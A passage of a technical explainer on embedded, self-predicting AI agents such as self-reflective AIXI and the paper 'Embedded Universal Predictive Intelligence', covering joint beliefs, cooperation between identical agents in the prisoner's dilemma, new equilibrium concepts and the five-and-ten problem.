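An agent that predicts its own actions can also notice when its hardware replaces the actions it chose with others. In the earlier cleaning robot example, AIXI kept returning to an irradiated room because it planned to work carefully every time. Self-reflective AIXI would learn that it usually smashes things in that room and choose the safe corridor instead.

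The robot stays out of the room and the swimmer stays on the island because neither assumes that it will act as it now intends. The robot's distrust of itself is justified and the swimmer's isn't, but they could learn this only from experience. An agent that trusted its future choices would swim, but it couldn't learn that the room makes it misbehave. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

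Wyeth tried to show that a moderate amount of self-trust is enough. Under the main theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment behaves almost optimally, even though it plans only one step ahead, if it is almost certain both of the environment and of its own way of choosing actions. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof expands the value of the agent's future as if the agent were right about the value of actions it doesn't take, but the agent may underestimate them. Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the argument, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

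### An agent that belongs to its universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, develops the joint approach into a theory of how such agents interact. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a universe, describes the agent and everything around it, including other agents. The agent updates the weight it gives each universe using both its actions and its percepts. The paper presents such agents as a useful idealisation of today's AI agents based on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations with a single model.

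Joint beliefs matter most when the agent's behaviour says something about the rest of the world. The paper calls this functional similarity. Two AI systems may have the same underlying model, animals may share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to the same problem. If ν is the environment and π the agent's policy, the degree of similarity is

S = log [w(ν and π together) / (w(ν) · w(π))]

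It is zero when knowing the policy reveals nothing about the environment.

A preference for short programs favours universes that contain similar agents. Suppose an agent's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and its opponent uses the same policy. Two separate sets of beliefs must each include this description, which takes about 2,000 bits in total, while a joint program can include it once and run it for both players. The total expected prediction error over the agent's life can't exceed the number of bits, so joint beliefs roughly halve the limit.

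The actual error may be far below either limit, so comparing the limits doesn't prove that joint beliefs give better predictions in any particular universe. But the paper proves that, on average over all universes weighted by the joint prior, an agent with joint beliefs predicts at least as well as one that separates the same beliefs into two independent parts.

The agent's predictions converge only if its own policy is among its hypotheses. The paper offers two ways to include it: reflective oracles and a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about a universal mixture of programs that can themselves query the device. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't give arbitrary outputs the probability that is missing because some programs never halt. But programs can query it only a limited number of times per output, so agents that use it can plan only a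 limited number of steps ahead.

### Playing against a copy

The clearest change in behaviour comes in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player receives 0. Defecting always brings a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round.

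Now suppose the players are exact copies and know it. An agent with joint beliefs reasons that its copy will make the same choice it does, so cooperating will earn it a reward of 2 and defecting only 1. It therefore cooperates.

The agents don't have to be told that they are copies. In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the next reward. Each gives a prior probability of α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. If the current probability of a copy is p, and an independent opponent would cooperate with probability c, the expected rewards are

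- cooperate: 2p + 2c(1 − p)
- defect: p + (1 + 2c)(1 − p)

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff exactly when p is above 1/2, so with α = 0.1, both agents start by defecting. But each round in which they act the same way is evidence that they are copies. Suppose an independent opponent would match a run of defections with probability 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three and 1/16 after four.

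| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability of a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.64 |

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate, and they continue forever.

The agents don't always start to cooperate. Some independent opponents would also defect forever, so a long run of defection can't rule them out. If such opponents have a weight of 0.02, agents with α below about 0.0196 never cooperate. Two identical agents can therefore end up with either 2 or 1 per round, depending on their prior. The paper argues that a preference for simplicity supports a large α.

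### New kinds of equilibrium

Nash equilibrium can't describe this cooperation, because it assumes that the other players' policies stay the same when one player considers a change. The paper proposes two alternatives:

| Equilibrium | What a player assumes when it considers a different action | Can copies cooperate in a single round? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' policies don't change | No |
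| Embedded | The others' policies may differ too, in a way that all players agree on | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | Whatever the player itself believes, if nothing that actually happens contradicts it | Yes |

In repeated games where players know their own rewards and see each other's actions, agents with joint beliefs come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if their beliefs include a grain of truth. If they also all start with the same beliefs, their play comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium.

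These results are weaker than they look when the players also have to learn how their rewards arise. The paper proves that in that case, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Each player only has to believe that every departure from its policy would be disastrous, as an agent with a dogmatic prior does.

Joint beliefs also aren't strictly necessary for cooperation. An AIXI-like agent could assign some weight to an environment in which the other player's move copies its own. It would go through the same stages as the agents above and end up cooperating, but because it falsely believed that its action caused the other player's. The paper defends joint beliefs on the grounds that the hypothesis of two identical agents is simple and can be true, whereas a large weight on the copying environment is harder to justify.

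### The five-and-ten problem

An agent with joint beliefs works out what would follow an action by dividing one probability by another:

P(consequence | action) = P(action and consequence) / P(action)

If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, it divides by zero when it conditions on that action. The paper therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has a positive probability. This holds if one of the agent's universes is completely random. Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI also meets this condition, so it wouldn't divide by zero even if it read its own program. It is still an open question what happens as an action's probability gets very close to zero.

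Even a defined answer can be a bad one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 because it has proved a misleading statement about what would happen if it took the $10. They think that, more generally, an agent that knows what it will do has trouble working out what would happen if it did something else.

The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose a robot has settled on the $5 and gives itself only a 0.001 probability of taking the $10. Most of this, 0.0009, comes from universes in which its arm malfunctions, grabs the $10 by mistake and drops it. The other 0.0001 comes from universes in which the arm works and the robot gets $10. Given that it takes the $10, it expects 0.1 × $10 = $1, so it takes the $5. The robot may be right that a malfunction is the most likely reason it would take the $10, but its $1 estimate doesn't measure what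 it would get by taking the $10 with a working arm.

Exploration can correct the mistake. If the robot picks a note at random on one step in 50, it takes the $10 with a working arm about 1 per cent of the time. Malfunctions then account for only about 8 per cent of the cases in which it takes the $10, so the expected reward for taking it rises to about $9.20 and the robot switches to the $10.

This works because the money doesn't depend on why the robot took it. But the reason for an action can matter, as it does for the two copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both defect on purpose but pick a random action 2 per cent of the time, each using its own coin. When one cooperates by chance, the other is almost certainly defecting, so cooperation earns 0.02 on average and defection earns 1.02. Both agents conclude that they should defect. If their shared program chose to cooperate, each would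 earn about 1.98, but the agents can't learn this from their random trials, because each agent's coin is independent of what the other does.

Consistent with this, Kim and Lee proved that a group of AIQI agents, which also take random actions, converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who care almost entirely about the next reward therefore defect whenever they choose deliberately, even if they are identical.

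Agents with joint beliefs still need a way to test what they believe about actions they avoid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adapting methods such as Thompson sampling, but leaves this to future work.
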